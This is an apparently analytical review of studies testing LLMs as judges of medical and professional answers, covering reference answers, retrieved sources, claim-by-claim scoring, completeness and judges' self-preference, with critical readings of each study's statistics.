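Reasoning did not reliably improve the verdicts. Pakull and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3 235B, only one of which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The reasoning version was better at deciding whether nursing texts contained stigmatising language. It was worse at scoring report summaries, with an average error of 1.30 points against 1.02 for the other version when both used the detailed rules. It was no better at choosing between discharge summaries. In the letters it raised fewer false alarms, but its recall was 0.62, compared with 0.90 for the other version.

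The last result suggests that reasoning made the model more reluctant to report errors rather than better at finding them. The graded scores may have a different explanation. Whether a summary deserves a 3 or a 4 depends on the standard these clinicians applied, and a model cannot work out that standard by thinking for longer. Another possible cause is that writing an explanation first narrows the spread of probabilities over the scores, as Wang and colleagues found in their tests. When they used the mean of that distribution to score answers, leaving out the explanation gave better accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning helped more when a judge had to pick the better of two answers and one was clearly worse. In Soumik's tests on LLMBar, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 74% to 87%.

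The detailed rules had helped to train the clinicians, but they increased the scoring error of all six models. Worked examples reduced scoring error for most models and improved pairwise accuracy for all six, but their effect on recall ranged from a gain of 16.7 percentage points to a loss of 14.8. No prompt improved performance in all three formats for any model, and the jury had no measurable benefit. A hospital that has tested a judge on five-point scores therefore can't assume that the same judge and prompt will work as a safety check.

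The audit covers one hospital and includes only 35 pairs of discharge summaries. Each format also used different texts, so the poor pairwise results may be partly due to the discharge summaries themselves. Pakull and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which might do better.

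## Judging factual accuracy

An LLM judge needs something to check a claim against. If an answer recommends injecting adrenaline into a vein, the judge can rely on what it learned in training, compare the answer with an expert's reference, or look up the route in a guideline retrieved by a search program. But the judge may have learned the same error as the model that wrote the answer. The reference may be out of date, or too short to settle whether an extra detail is true. The search may return the wrong document, or the judge may misread what the search returns.

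### Judging from the model's own knowledge

The cheapest check is to have a judge rely on its own knowledge, because it needs only the question and the answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested the limits of this method with 160 business and finance questions. Financial professionals wrote the questions and reference answers, spending about an hour on each pair. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease with uneven payments affects a company's accounts after nine months. The payments total $21,000, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000 of that and must record the other $4,875 as owed.

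Six models answered these questions, along with 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked all 1,200 responses and failed any that contained a mistake. Five of the models then judged the responses, with different references in the prompt.

Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges had answered correctly themselves. GPT-4o got about a third of the finance questions wrong. On the questions it could not answer, its agreement with the experts about which of two responses was correct fell from a kappa of 0.86 to 0.16 when its own answer served as the reference.

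Every judge did better with an expert-written reference. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that answered fewer than half of the finance questions correctly, could judge better with such a reference than GPT-4o could without one. Comparing two answers takes less knowledge than working out the answer to a question. The table shows how the choice of reference affected agreement on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly.

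| Reference in the prompt | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| An expert's answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, known to be correct | 0.61 |
| The answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| An expert's answer, altered to be wrong | 0.21 |

Each figure has a margin of error of 0.06 to 0.08, so the top two may not really differ. An expert could therefore save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing one, at least for questions the model can answer. The check is still necessary, because when Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, they found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

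The researchers excluded the 14% of responses on which the experts had no clear verdict. Agreement would probably be lower with these responses included, and lower still on questions without a single correct answer.

All the judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024, and there appears to be no replication with 2026 models. The closest recent evidence is in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026). On 500 pairs, a judge with neither a reference answer nor background knowledge in its prompt reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645, where guessing would give 0.5. Background knowledge raised this to 0.852, and a reference answer raised it to 0.919. Part of the reference's advantage came from the correct answers in this test repeating it. The results suggest that references still help, but the experiment didn't test whether a judge's accuracy still depends on being able to answer the question.

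Newer models can answer many more questions than GPT-4o could, so a judge's average agreement with experts should rise, but the judge may still miss the remaining errors. Suppose a product built on a 2026 model answers 95 of 100 tax questions correctly, and the same model judges those answers without a reference. If it makes the same five errors when judging, it passes all 100 answers. Its raw agreement with experts is then 95%, but its recall of wrong answers is zero.

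Using a judge from another company may not help, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts by one automated judge on HealthBench. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their mistakes had been independent.

### When the reference misleads the judge

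Judges in *No Free Labels* performed worse with altered references than with no reference. If they had followed the altered references completely, they would have rejected the correct responses along with most of the wrong ones, and kappa would have been close to zero. Kappa was actually 0.21, which suggests that the judges sometimes relied on their own knowledge instead.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested whether judges follow the reference they are given by swapping correct references for false ones. Judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. The paper treats this as a failure because the judge's task was to grade against the reference regardless of its training. That standard is right when the references are sound, since a judge that overrides them reintroduces its own mistakes. But if a reference comes from a superseded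 guideline, the judge may be right to override it. A pass or fail grade doesn't show whether the judge overrode a sound reference or an outdated one. A better prompt would ask the judge to report any suspected error in the reference separately, so that an expert can decide.

Outdated references are a problem in medical tests. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions and had models answer in their own words. Six medical experts then marked 1,200 answers with the official answers in front of them. They discarded 167 answers because the questions were invalid, many of them poorly written or outdated.

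An LLM judge marked the same answers. On the 743 that remained after further exclusions, its agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.649. The published totals imply the following counts.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 187 | 33 | 220 |
| Experts fail | 83 | 440 | 523 |
| Total | 270 | 473 | 743 |

The judge caught 84% of the faulty answers, but experts had failed 31% of the answers it passed, so a pass from this judge would be weak assurance for a patient. The experts agreed much more closely with one another (kappa = 0.92), though that figure comes from only 15 control questions, after the researchers removed one expert whose marks differed from the rest.

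To find out why judges and experts disagree, a senior physician reviewed 74 answers on which an expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven LLM judges. Three were excluded because the official answer conflicted with current medical knowledge. The table shows the most common features of the other 71. Some answers had more than one.

| Feature of the answer | Answers | Expert passed | All seven judges passed |
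|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer, with an error in unnecessary extra content | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Answer to a valid reading of the question that the official answer did not intend | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Medical term that does not exist | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Expected answer, with less detail | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Misspelt or wrongly written medical term | 10 | 1 | 9 |

One question describes a woman with heavy periods, fatigue and an enlarged uterus, and the official answer is "anaemia, uterine myomas". Judges tended to pass answers that contained the expected diagnosis, even if the explanation had a serious mistake, and to fail sensible answers that addressed something else. Removing the answer options had also made some questions ambiguous. Three of them asked for the incorrect statement in a list, and without the list the models made up false statements.

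Lasik and colleagues conclude that the judges relied on surface overlap with the reference. The judges may have checked for the expected facts and not just the expected words, but either way they didn't check the rest of the answer closely enough. The table can't show how common each problem is, because it includes only cases where seven judges agreed and an expert disagreed with them. The outlying expert also supplied 13 of the 20 answers in the second row, so the evidence that judges reject valid alternatives is weaker than the evidence that they overlook errors in extra content.

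*Beyond Case Law* used Korean questions on fire-safety law. Its automated judge matched human raters on 88.3% of answers, and most of its errors came from being too strict. Many of the answers it wrongly failed gave correct details that the official answer left out. Some official answers were short replies that fire officials had written to the public, and the judge treated anything more specific as a fault. It also wrongly passed a few general answers that did not name the responsible body, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

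The prompt may partly explain the judge's strictness. The judge had to give a single digit showing whether an answer was both factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", so a fail could mean that the answer was false or only incomplete. The human raters had the relevant laws and the official answers but no specialist legal training, so a fire-safety lawyer might have found mistakes that both they and the judge missed.

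The Polish and Korean judges had the same difficulty with short references. A reference such as "Anaemia, uterine myomas" gives a judge no basis for assessing an answer's three further sentences about treatment. The Polish judges usually ignored such additions, while the Korean judge often penalised them. A better reference would include the details that a good answer might add and the errors that should fail an answer.

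Even a longer reference is a poor standard when many answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, judges assessing 310 summaries flagged more correct sentences as errors when they had a reference summary. Under one of the two scoring methods, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. The paper concludes that a reference helps when it states the only acceptable answer and does harm when it states one of many.

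### Checking against retrieved sources

Retrieved documents can supply details that a short reference lacks, and an organisation can update them without rewriting all its reference answers. But the judge has to receive the right document. One question in *Beyond Case Law* asks whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is "windowless" and therefore needs extra equipment, such as sprinklers. The fire-safety decree sets the test but relies on a building decree to define floor area. A search based on the question's wording may find only the fire-safety decree.

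The better of two general-purpose embedding models in the study found 54% of the relevant documents, on average, among its top ten results. In a separate test, the researchers gave five language models only one of the two documents needed to answer each question and let them say that they could not answer. GPT-4o said so in 72% of cases, and the other four models in 43% to 54%. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, but a judge with incomplete sources would probably also give verdicts that those sources can't support.

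A search can also return an obsolete document. Korea split its fire-safety code into two new codes in 2022, but commercial search engines often still ranked the old code first because it had collected more clicks. Models trained on older text also cited the old code's standards. A judge that checked an answer based on the new codes against its own knowledge and a web search could find that both sources supported the old code, and wrongly fail the answer.

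Even with the correct passage, judges are better at some checks than others. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested answers to questions about official UK public-health guidance. They gave the judge, gpt-oss-120b, a reference answer and the guidance passage each question was based on. Two expert reviewers assessed 100 of the same answers.

Two of the criteria concerned facts. An answer met "faithfulness" if it added no claims or advice beyond those in the passage. It met "factual consistency" if the parts related to the guidance were accurate and preserved its meaning. Both criteria measure agreement with a source, which the first section called faithfulness. They don't measure whether the source is correct.

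| Kappa | Two reviewers | Judge and reviewer 1 | Judge and reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added claims ("faithfulness") | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| No distortion ("factual consistency") | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The judge agreed with the reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other when an answer added a claim that wasn't in the passage, but barely better than chance when an answer changed the meaning of the passage while keeping most of its wording. For example, if the guidance tells parents to keep a child at home until 48 hours after the last episode of diarrhoea, an answer that also recommends a herbal tea makes the first kind of error. An answer that says "48 hours after the first episode" makes the second, and could lead parents to send an infectious child back to nursery.

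A shortage of distorted answers could also have lowered kappa, but the two reviewers faced the same shortage and still reached 0.46 with each other. With only 100 answers, the judge's kappa values are uncertain. The 95% interval was −0.13 to 0.27 with one reviewer and −0.03 to 0.37 with the other, and the second interval overlaps with the reviewers' own, which was 0.27 to 0.65. Feldman and colleagues call factual consistency critical for public health and sensibly advise against treating the judge's scores for it as definitive.

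Even the best model met the judge's faithfulness criterion in only 64% of its answers, but the other 36% did not necessarily contain invented claims. The answering models received up to 15 passages of guidance, while the judge received only one. If a model added correct official advice from another passage, the judge would count it as unsupported. Giving the judge every passage the answering model had used would remove many of these errors, though it would also give the judge more text to misread.

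Judges can also accept claims that the cited passage does not support. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study by Qian and colleagues that found this. The paper itself tests judges with deliberately incomplete records and scores each finding by the reason the judge gives. This is a useful precaution because a judge can easily flag a faulty answer for the wrong reason. Asking the judge to quote the sentence that supports or contradicts each claim lets a reviewer spot such cases quickly.

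### Scoring each claim separately

A verdict on a whole answer gives no indication of which claim is wrong. Min and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with FActScore, which they developed on biographies written by language models. A model splits the text into short statements that each contain one fact, and a checker looks for support for each one in Wikipedia. The score is the supported share:

S = supported claims / all claims in the answer

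A system's score is the average over its answers. This method shows where an error is and lets a judge check one short claim at a time against a source, but it gives every claim the same weight.

Methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, is normally taken once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can be fatal. Suppose answers are scored by the share of their claims that are true. One answer makes 20 claims about the drug. Nineteen are true, including that it comes as tablets and can cause nausea, but the other tells the patient to take it every day. This answer scores 0.95. A second answer makes ten claims and gives the weekly schedule correctly, but it scores 0.80 because it gets the drug's approval date and the colour of the tablets wrong.

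An answer with one error among n claims scores 1 − 1/n, even if the error is dangerous. Such an answer would score 0.90 with ten claims and 0.98 with 50, so a model could improve its score by adding trivial facts. Averaging across answers hides the error further. If a system gave 100 answers of 20 claims each, and five of them contained the error but everything else was correct, the system would score 0.9975.

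Failing every answer in which a checker finds an unsupported claim magnifies the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, it will reject at least one claim in 64% of answers made up of 20 true claims. It is better to rate each unsupported claim by the harm it could do and send the serious ones to a clinician, who would then read a few sentences instead of every answer. However, the clinician would not see false claims that the checker had accepted.

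VeriFact (Chung and colleagues, 2025) checks text about a patient claim by claim against the patient's medical record. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes the system. For each of 100 hospital patients, Chung's team took a clinician's written account of the stay and had a language model write another. They split both accounts into sentences and, separately, into single claims. VeriFact then searched the patient's record for evidence, and an LLM judge decided whether the record supported each statement.

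Three clinicians spent a combined 1,618 hours checking the same 13,290 statements, or about seven minutes per statement. VeriFact's best version agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Agreement among the clinicians ranged from 66.6% for clinician-written sentences to 88.5% for single claims from model-written text.

Genovese and colleagues conclude that such judges can match or exceed the average clinician at this task. The comparison somewhat favours VeriFact, because it was measured against the combined verdict, while the clinicians were measured against one another. The figures are also raw agreement, which makes a judge that rarely rejects anything look better than it is. The review mentions difficulties with negative verdicts.

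Single claims were more practical than sentences because only 0.4% of them were invalid as statements to check, compared with 19.8% of the sentences. But splitting sentences into claims can lose conditions. For example, "Repeat the dose after five minutes if there is no improvement" becomes bad advice if the program keeps only "repeat the dose after five minutes".

VeriFact often marked statements in the clinicians' own text as unsupported. A doctor may remember something the patient said that nobody entered in the record, and a checker that uses only the record can't confirm it. "Unsupported" covers false statements and true ones that the record doesn't support. A separate label for statements that the record contradicts would help, because these are more likely to be errors.

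### When the judge finds an error that reviewers missed

Experts also overlook errors, though the studies so far mostly treat their verdicts as correct. Genovese and colleagues cite a study of 94 medical questions in which an LLM judge caught inaccuracies that human reviewers had missed. The original paper, *Towards Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Medical Q&A Evaluation* (Krolik, Mahal and colleagues, 2024), supports this with a single example.

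The questions were about the medical charts of six patients. Most of the authors worked for Suki AI, whose question-answering system they were evaluating. GPT-4o scored the system's answers from 0 to 3 on six qualities, with a reference answer in the prompt. One question asked whether a patient had been prescribed treatment for asthma. The system's answer listed five medicines, including benzonatate, which suppresses coughs and is not a usual asthma treatment. The medical team gave the answer full marks on every quality, but GPT-4o gave it 2 for medical correctness, with an explanation of why benzonatate did not belong on the list.

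GPT-4o was right about benzonatate, and a busy reviewer could easily miss one wrong item in a list of drugs. But its explanation did not mention the larger problem that the answer left out five of the eight entries in the reference, including the inhalers Stiolto and Spiriva and the steroid methylprednisolone. The team had given the answer full marks for completeness. GPT-4o took off one point, but the only reason it gave was the presence of benzonatate. It also deducted a point for succinctness while calling the answer "highly relevant and succinct".

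The example shows that a judge can catch an error experts have missed, but not how often this happens. With the best prompt, GPT-4o's scores for medical correctness still differed from the team's by an average of 0.62 points on the four-level scale. Some of those differences may have come from the team's mistakes and others from the judge's.

Krolik and colleagues suggest using the judge as a second reader. Their team took about six hours to score the 94 answers, but only 35 minutes with GPT-4o, including 25 for a medical professional to review the scores. Much of that saving may come from the professional seeing the judge's scores before forming an opinion, which could lead them to accept its mistakes. If clinicians scored the answers first and then checked the problems the judge flagged, they would save less time but be more likely to catch errors that either had missed.

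To measure how often the judge is right in such disputes, a clinician would have to settle them without knowing which verdict was the judge's. The clinician would also need to check some answers that the judge and the team agreed on, because both could have overlooked the same error, as they nearly did with the missing asthma drugs.

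## Judging relevance, completeness and usefulness

Unlike its truth, an answer's relevance, completeness and usefulness depend on who is reading it. One American physician recently asked an AI tool what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass. "Three centimetres" is a complete answer for a physician, but it is almost useless to a patient who has just found the word "nodule" in a scan report and wants to know whether it could be cancer. Four paragraphs on causes and follow-up scans would help the patient but waste the physician's time.

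A judge asked to pick the "more complete" answer without being told who the reader is has to guess. Longer answers usually cover more, so the judge can easily mistake length for completeness, and it can mistake detail for clarity in the same way. Neither length nor detail is a good measure when a specialist wants the one fact that changes a decision. An obstetrician who asks whether oral fluconazole is safe in pregnancy, and what to prescribe if it isn't, needs the name of the alternative, so a single sentence that names one is more useful than a long review of the evidence that doesn't.

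### What dietitians and psychologists wanted

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared an LLM judge with specialists in two fields where advice has to suit the client. They wrote 25 questions on dietetics and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field. They also compared each pair of answers on two narrower points, such as which was explained more clearly, and gave reasons for their choices.

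GPT-4 then judged the same pairs, with the answers in random order. It judged them once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist. The table shows how often it agreed with the experts.

| Criterion | Dietetics | Dietetics, expert role | Mental health | Mental health, expert role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
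| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

Guessing would give about 50% agreement. The experts agreed with one another on the better answer 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, and GPT-4 agreed with them less often in both fields.

The differences between criteria are much less certain. Each of the 25 pairs had two narrower questions, spread over five criteria, so each criterion covered only about ten pairs. The fall in clarity from 70% to 40% is therefore a difference of about three pairs. The expert role's gain of 4 percentage points in each field is a difference of one pair. Even the 68% has a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 83%.

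The experts' reasons are more informative than these percentages. Szymanski and colleagues found that GPT-4 often equated clarity with detail, while the experts wanted simple language in a sensible order. One psychologist praised an answer as "short, sweet, and to the point" because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and a long list of symptoms could cause needless worry. Another preferred an answer that mainly told the person to get help and develop a treatment plan, because someone in that position probably didn't need an overview of diagnosis and treatment.

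The experts judged extra information by what the client could do with it, so they did not always prefer shorter answers. One dietitian chose the more educational of two meal plans because it explained why each food was included, which would help the client choose well without a plan. An instruction to prefer brevity would therefore replace one crude rule with another.

According to Szymanski and colleagues, experts also pointed out serious problems, including harmful content, that GPT-4 did not flag. One psychologist condemned an answer for telling the reader what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations mostly repeated details from the question or the answers.

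Ten lay people in each field also chose the better answer overall. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, and 76% when it took the role of an expert. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers train models mainly on the preferences of lay people, which would incline a model acting as judge towards the answers lay people prefer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

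The researchers report that the gap between lay people and experts in their agreement with GPT-4 is highly significant (p < 0.0001), which looks too strong. Every overall agreement rate between GPT-4 and a group of human raters is a multiple of 4%, which would be the case if the researchers had compared GPT-4 with one pooled verdict on each of 25 questions. The gap would then be four questions in dietetics and five in mental health. It is in the same direction in both fields, but its size is uncertain.

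### Defining completeness more narrowly

A stricter definition might stop a judge from treating length as completeness. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) used one in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of 400 questions that people posted under YouTube videos about eye conditions. An answer scored 3 for completeness if it addressed every explicit medical question in the comment, 2 if it addressed some and 1 if it addressed none, and extra material did not raise the score.

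Four models answered the questions under several prompts. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3, judged the answers against references written by an ophthalmologist, and Llama 3.3 70B settled their disagreements. A senior ophthalmologist and an ophthalmology resident then independently rated 640 of the answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters.

| | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
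|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The judge agreed with each doctor more closely than the doctors agreed with each other on accuracy and empathy, but less closely on completeness. Bulla and colleagues think the raters differed over which parts of a comment counted as questions. Suppose someone writes, "I had cataract surgery in May and still see a flicker at night. My surgeon isn't worried. Should I get a second opinion?" The only explicit question is about a second opinion, but a doctor might call an answer incomplete if it didn't address the flicker. The judge gave higher completeness scores than the senior ophthalmologist did, which is consistent with the judge checking only whether an answer addressed the stated question.

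Two features of the study make the judge look better at rating accuracy than it otherwise would. The senior ophthalmologist had also written the reference answers, so the judge used that doctor's own view of each question. The researchers had also chosen the sample so that the judge had marked about half the answers inaccurate, and an even mix tends to raise kappa.

The completeness scores had the opposite problem, since most answers got full marks. But the two doctors rated the same skewed sample and still reached an agreement of 0.57, so the skew alone does not explain the judge's lower figures.

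### Newer judges

Models newer than GPT-4 are better judges in some settings. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested judges that included GPT-5, Claude and Gemini on five clinical tasks. On emergency-room cases, Claude agreed with physicians 91% of the time, compared with 88% agreement among the physicians. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, while Gemini agreed 68% of the time. No model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five tasks.

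Agreement between LLM judges and experts also varies by criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians in which even the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because good agreement on factual completeness may not extend to safety or treatment choice.

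Some failures of completeness are easy to detect. Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, tested a Korean system on 120 multi-part questions, such as a request to review a blood-pressure trend, say whether it was worrying and suggest lifestyle changes. One version of the system sent each question to a single specialised component and so ran only about a third of the components needed, while the other version ran nearly all of them.

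Four judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, rated the second version higher for usefulness and completeness. Two human evaluators preferred it in 67% and 68% of pairs. A judge can evidently detect when an answer skips half the question. It is harder to choose between two complete answers that differ in what they put first, and answers from leading products are more likely to differ in that way.

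### Real questions from practising physicians

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of judges and specialists on these criteria. Its 620 questions, known as Real-POCQi, include the one about the pulmonary nodule. They came from physicians who used OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. A language model lightly reworded each question to protect privacy.

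The study compared OpenEvidence with three general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The raters were 149 practising physicians in 36 states, who each saw questions from their own specialty. For each question, a physician compared the answers of two randomly chosen systems, in random order and identical formatting, without knowing which systems had written them. About two-thirds of the physicians saw only the text, and the rest also saw the citations. The physicians rated each pair on five criteria, using a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and made 1,156 comparisons in all.

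The main result is the win difference, which is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. The table shows it in percentage points for the physicians who saw only text.

| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
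| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs on the same criteria, also without seeing names. Feng, Patel and colleagues ranked the four systems by each judge's ratings and compared each ranking with the physicians', using Kendall's tau averaged over the five criteria. Four systems form six pairs of systems, so the five criteria give 30 comparisons. The last column is calculated from the average taus.

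| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |
| All three as a jury | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |

Feng, Patel and colleagues report that the judges generally agreed with physicians on the best system and differed on the rest. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because a judge that always put OpenEvidence first and ordered the other three at random would have an average tau of 0.5, higher than any judge in the table. Its tau could not fall below zero on any criterion, even if it reversed the physicians' order of the other three. GPT-5.5 and the jury did fall below zero, so each must have put another system first on at least one criterion.

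The judges came closest to the physicians on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer. GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer of a pair. Its win difference for completeness was +29 points when its answer was longer and −41 when it was shorter. OpenEvidence was the only system that stayed ahead on completeness even when its answers were shorter. The judges' agreement with physicians on this criterion may therefore partly reflect a shared preference for length. The study can't show how much of that preference reflects better coverage.

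### Why GPT-5.5 ranked its own answers so high

Physicians put GPT-5.5 last on all five criteria, but as a judge it strongly favoured its own answers, especially for accuracy and clinical usefulness. It could have done this without knowing which answers were its own, because earlier research found that model judges favour text they find predictable, and a model's own writing is predictable to it. The model also probably applies the same priorities when it answers and when it judges. If it left out a drug interaction because it gave the interaction little weight, it is unlikely to penalise the omission as a judge.

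Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference on the same 620 questions with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Seven of them were not in the earlier study. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without names. For each answer, the researchers calculated

D = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

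First place counts as 1, so a positive D means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. D compares ranks for the same answer, so writing well does not in itself make a model appear to favor its own work. The average D was 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and it was positive for all eight models. If the other judges ranked an answer fifth on average, the model that wrote it would typically rank it just above fourth.

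The figure slightly overstates how far each judge lifts its own answer. A judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down, which makes the ranks given by other judges look harsher. If all eight models did this equally, each would be lifting its own answer by about 1.07 places. D also compares judges only with one another, so we can't tell from it which ranking a physician would support.

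Self-preference persisted when the judges had no scoring criteria. Telling them who had written each answer reduced it by less than a tenth of a place, so hiding the names does not remove the bias. In simulated consultations with patients, it was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

These results may help explain why the jury of three did worse than Gemini or Claude alone. The jury rated answers from all three of its own members, as well as from OpenEvidence, which had no model on the jury. The usual advice to choose a judge from another model family therefore applies to every member of a jury. Where that is impossible, researchers can at least discard each judge's ratings of its own answers.

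### Why the judges exaggerated the margins

The judges also reported larger win differences than the physicians did. This would happen even if a judge always picked the answer that most physicians preferred. Suppose that, for every question, 55% of physicians prefer system A and 45% prefer system B. The physicians' win difference is 10 points, but the judge gives A every win and reports a difference of 100 points, because its choices don't show that the physicians were split.

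The prompt, which told the judges to reserve ties for "genuinely indistinguishable answers", probably added to the effect. When physicians compared Gemini with Claude on accuracy, they called the two about equal in 45% of cases. A judge that turns many of those ties into wins will produce wider gaps if its choices consistently favour one system. A 60-point lead from a judge is therefore no evidence that physicians would notice much difference.

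### How far to trust the physicians' ranking

With only four systems, a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of reaching a tau of 0.67 or more. The five criteria add less evidence than five separate studies would, because the physicians ranked the systems similarly on all of them.

Part of the physicians' ranking was also close to random. On accuracy, Claude and Gemini were 0.6 points apart, and the 95% interval around each score was about 15 points wide. A judge that ranked Gemini above Claude was therefore penalized for the order of two models that the physicians' scores did not clearly separate. GPT-5.5's last place on accuracy is much more certain, so the finding that it rated its own answers highly is more reliable than the exact correlations.

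The researchers gave the judges one prompt and no reference answers, and set the judges' reasoning to "minimal". More reasoning, or a prompt tuned on physicians' ratings, might have brought the judges' scores closer to the physicians'. The results show how a model performs as a judge without task-specific tuning, which is how many evaluations use one.

Feng, Patel and colleagues report that the physicians agreed with one another 74% to 77% of the time, which overstates their agreement. The study counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one point on the five-point scale, and ratings chosen at random would meet that standard 52% of the time. Weighted kappa was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the criteria and 0.09 on verifiability. The paper describes most of these values as "moderate to high", which also overstates the agreement.

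The low figure for verifiability is unsurprising, since most of the physicians had to say, without seeing the citations, which answer was easier to check. Among those who did see them, OpenEvidence's lead on verifiability grew from 26 points to 60. The judges worked from the text alone, so their disagreement with physicians about sources is weak evidence of how they would perform if they could see the sources.

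OpenEvidence's part in the study is the most obvious reason for caution. The company supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. But none of the paper's authors is affiliated with the company, and the statistician fixed the analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which.

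Familiarity with the product may have helped OpenEvidence, whose accuracy lead was 34 points among physicians with an account and 23 among those without one. A 23-point lead is still clear, though physicians who answer a company's email may differ from those who ignore it. These concerns apply mainly to OpenEvidence's first place and less to the order of the other three systems, where the judges did worst.

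### Physicians who preferred the general-purpose models

In the same month, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues that found nearly the opposite. One part used 100 questions that doctors at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, had asked the system's own version of ChatGPT. Three physicians from a panel of twelve scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which AI system had written it. *Medicine*, Dennstädt's article for the German news site Heise, gives the average scores.

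| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general-purpose models beat the clinical tools both on average and on most individual questions. The systems did not differ significantly on safety. Reviewers often commented that OpenEvidence's answers left out clinical content or were hard to follow, but the physicians in the Real-POCQi study rated its answers the most complete.

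Newer versions of the general-purpose models can't explain the reversal. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat OpenEvidence in one and lost to it in the other, and later versions of GPT and Claude should have narrowed OpenEvidence's lead. OpenEvidence itself may have improved between the two tests. The way the researchers collected its answers could also matter. Feng, Patel and colleagues used a programming interface because copying answers from the website can garble or cut them. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence says it refused the New York group access to that interface. If the group copied answers from the website instead, copying could have caused some of the apparent omissions.

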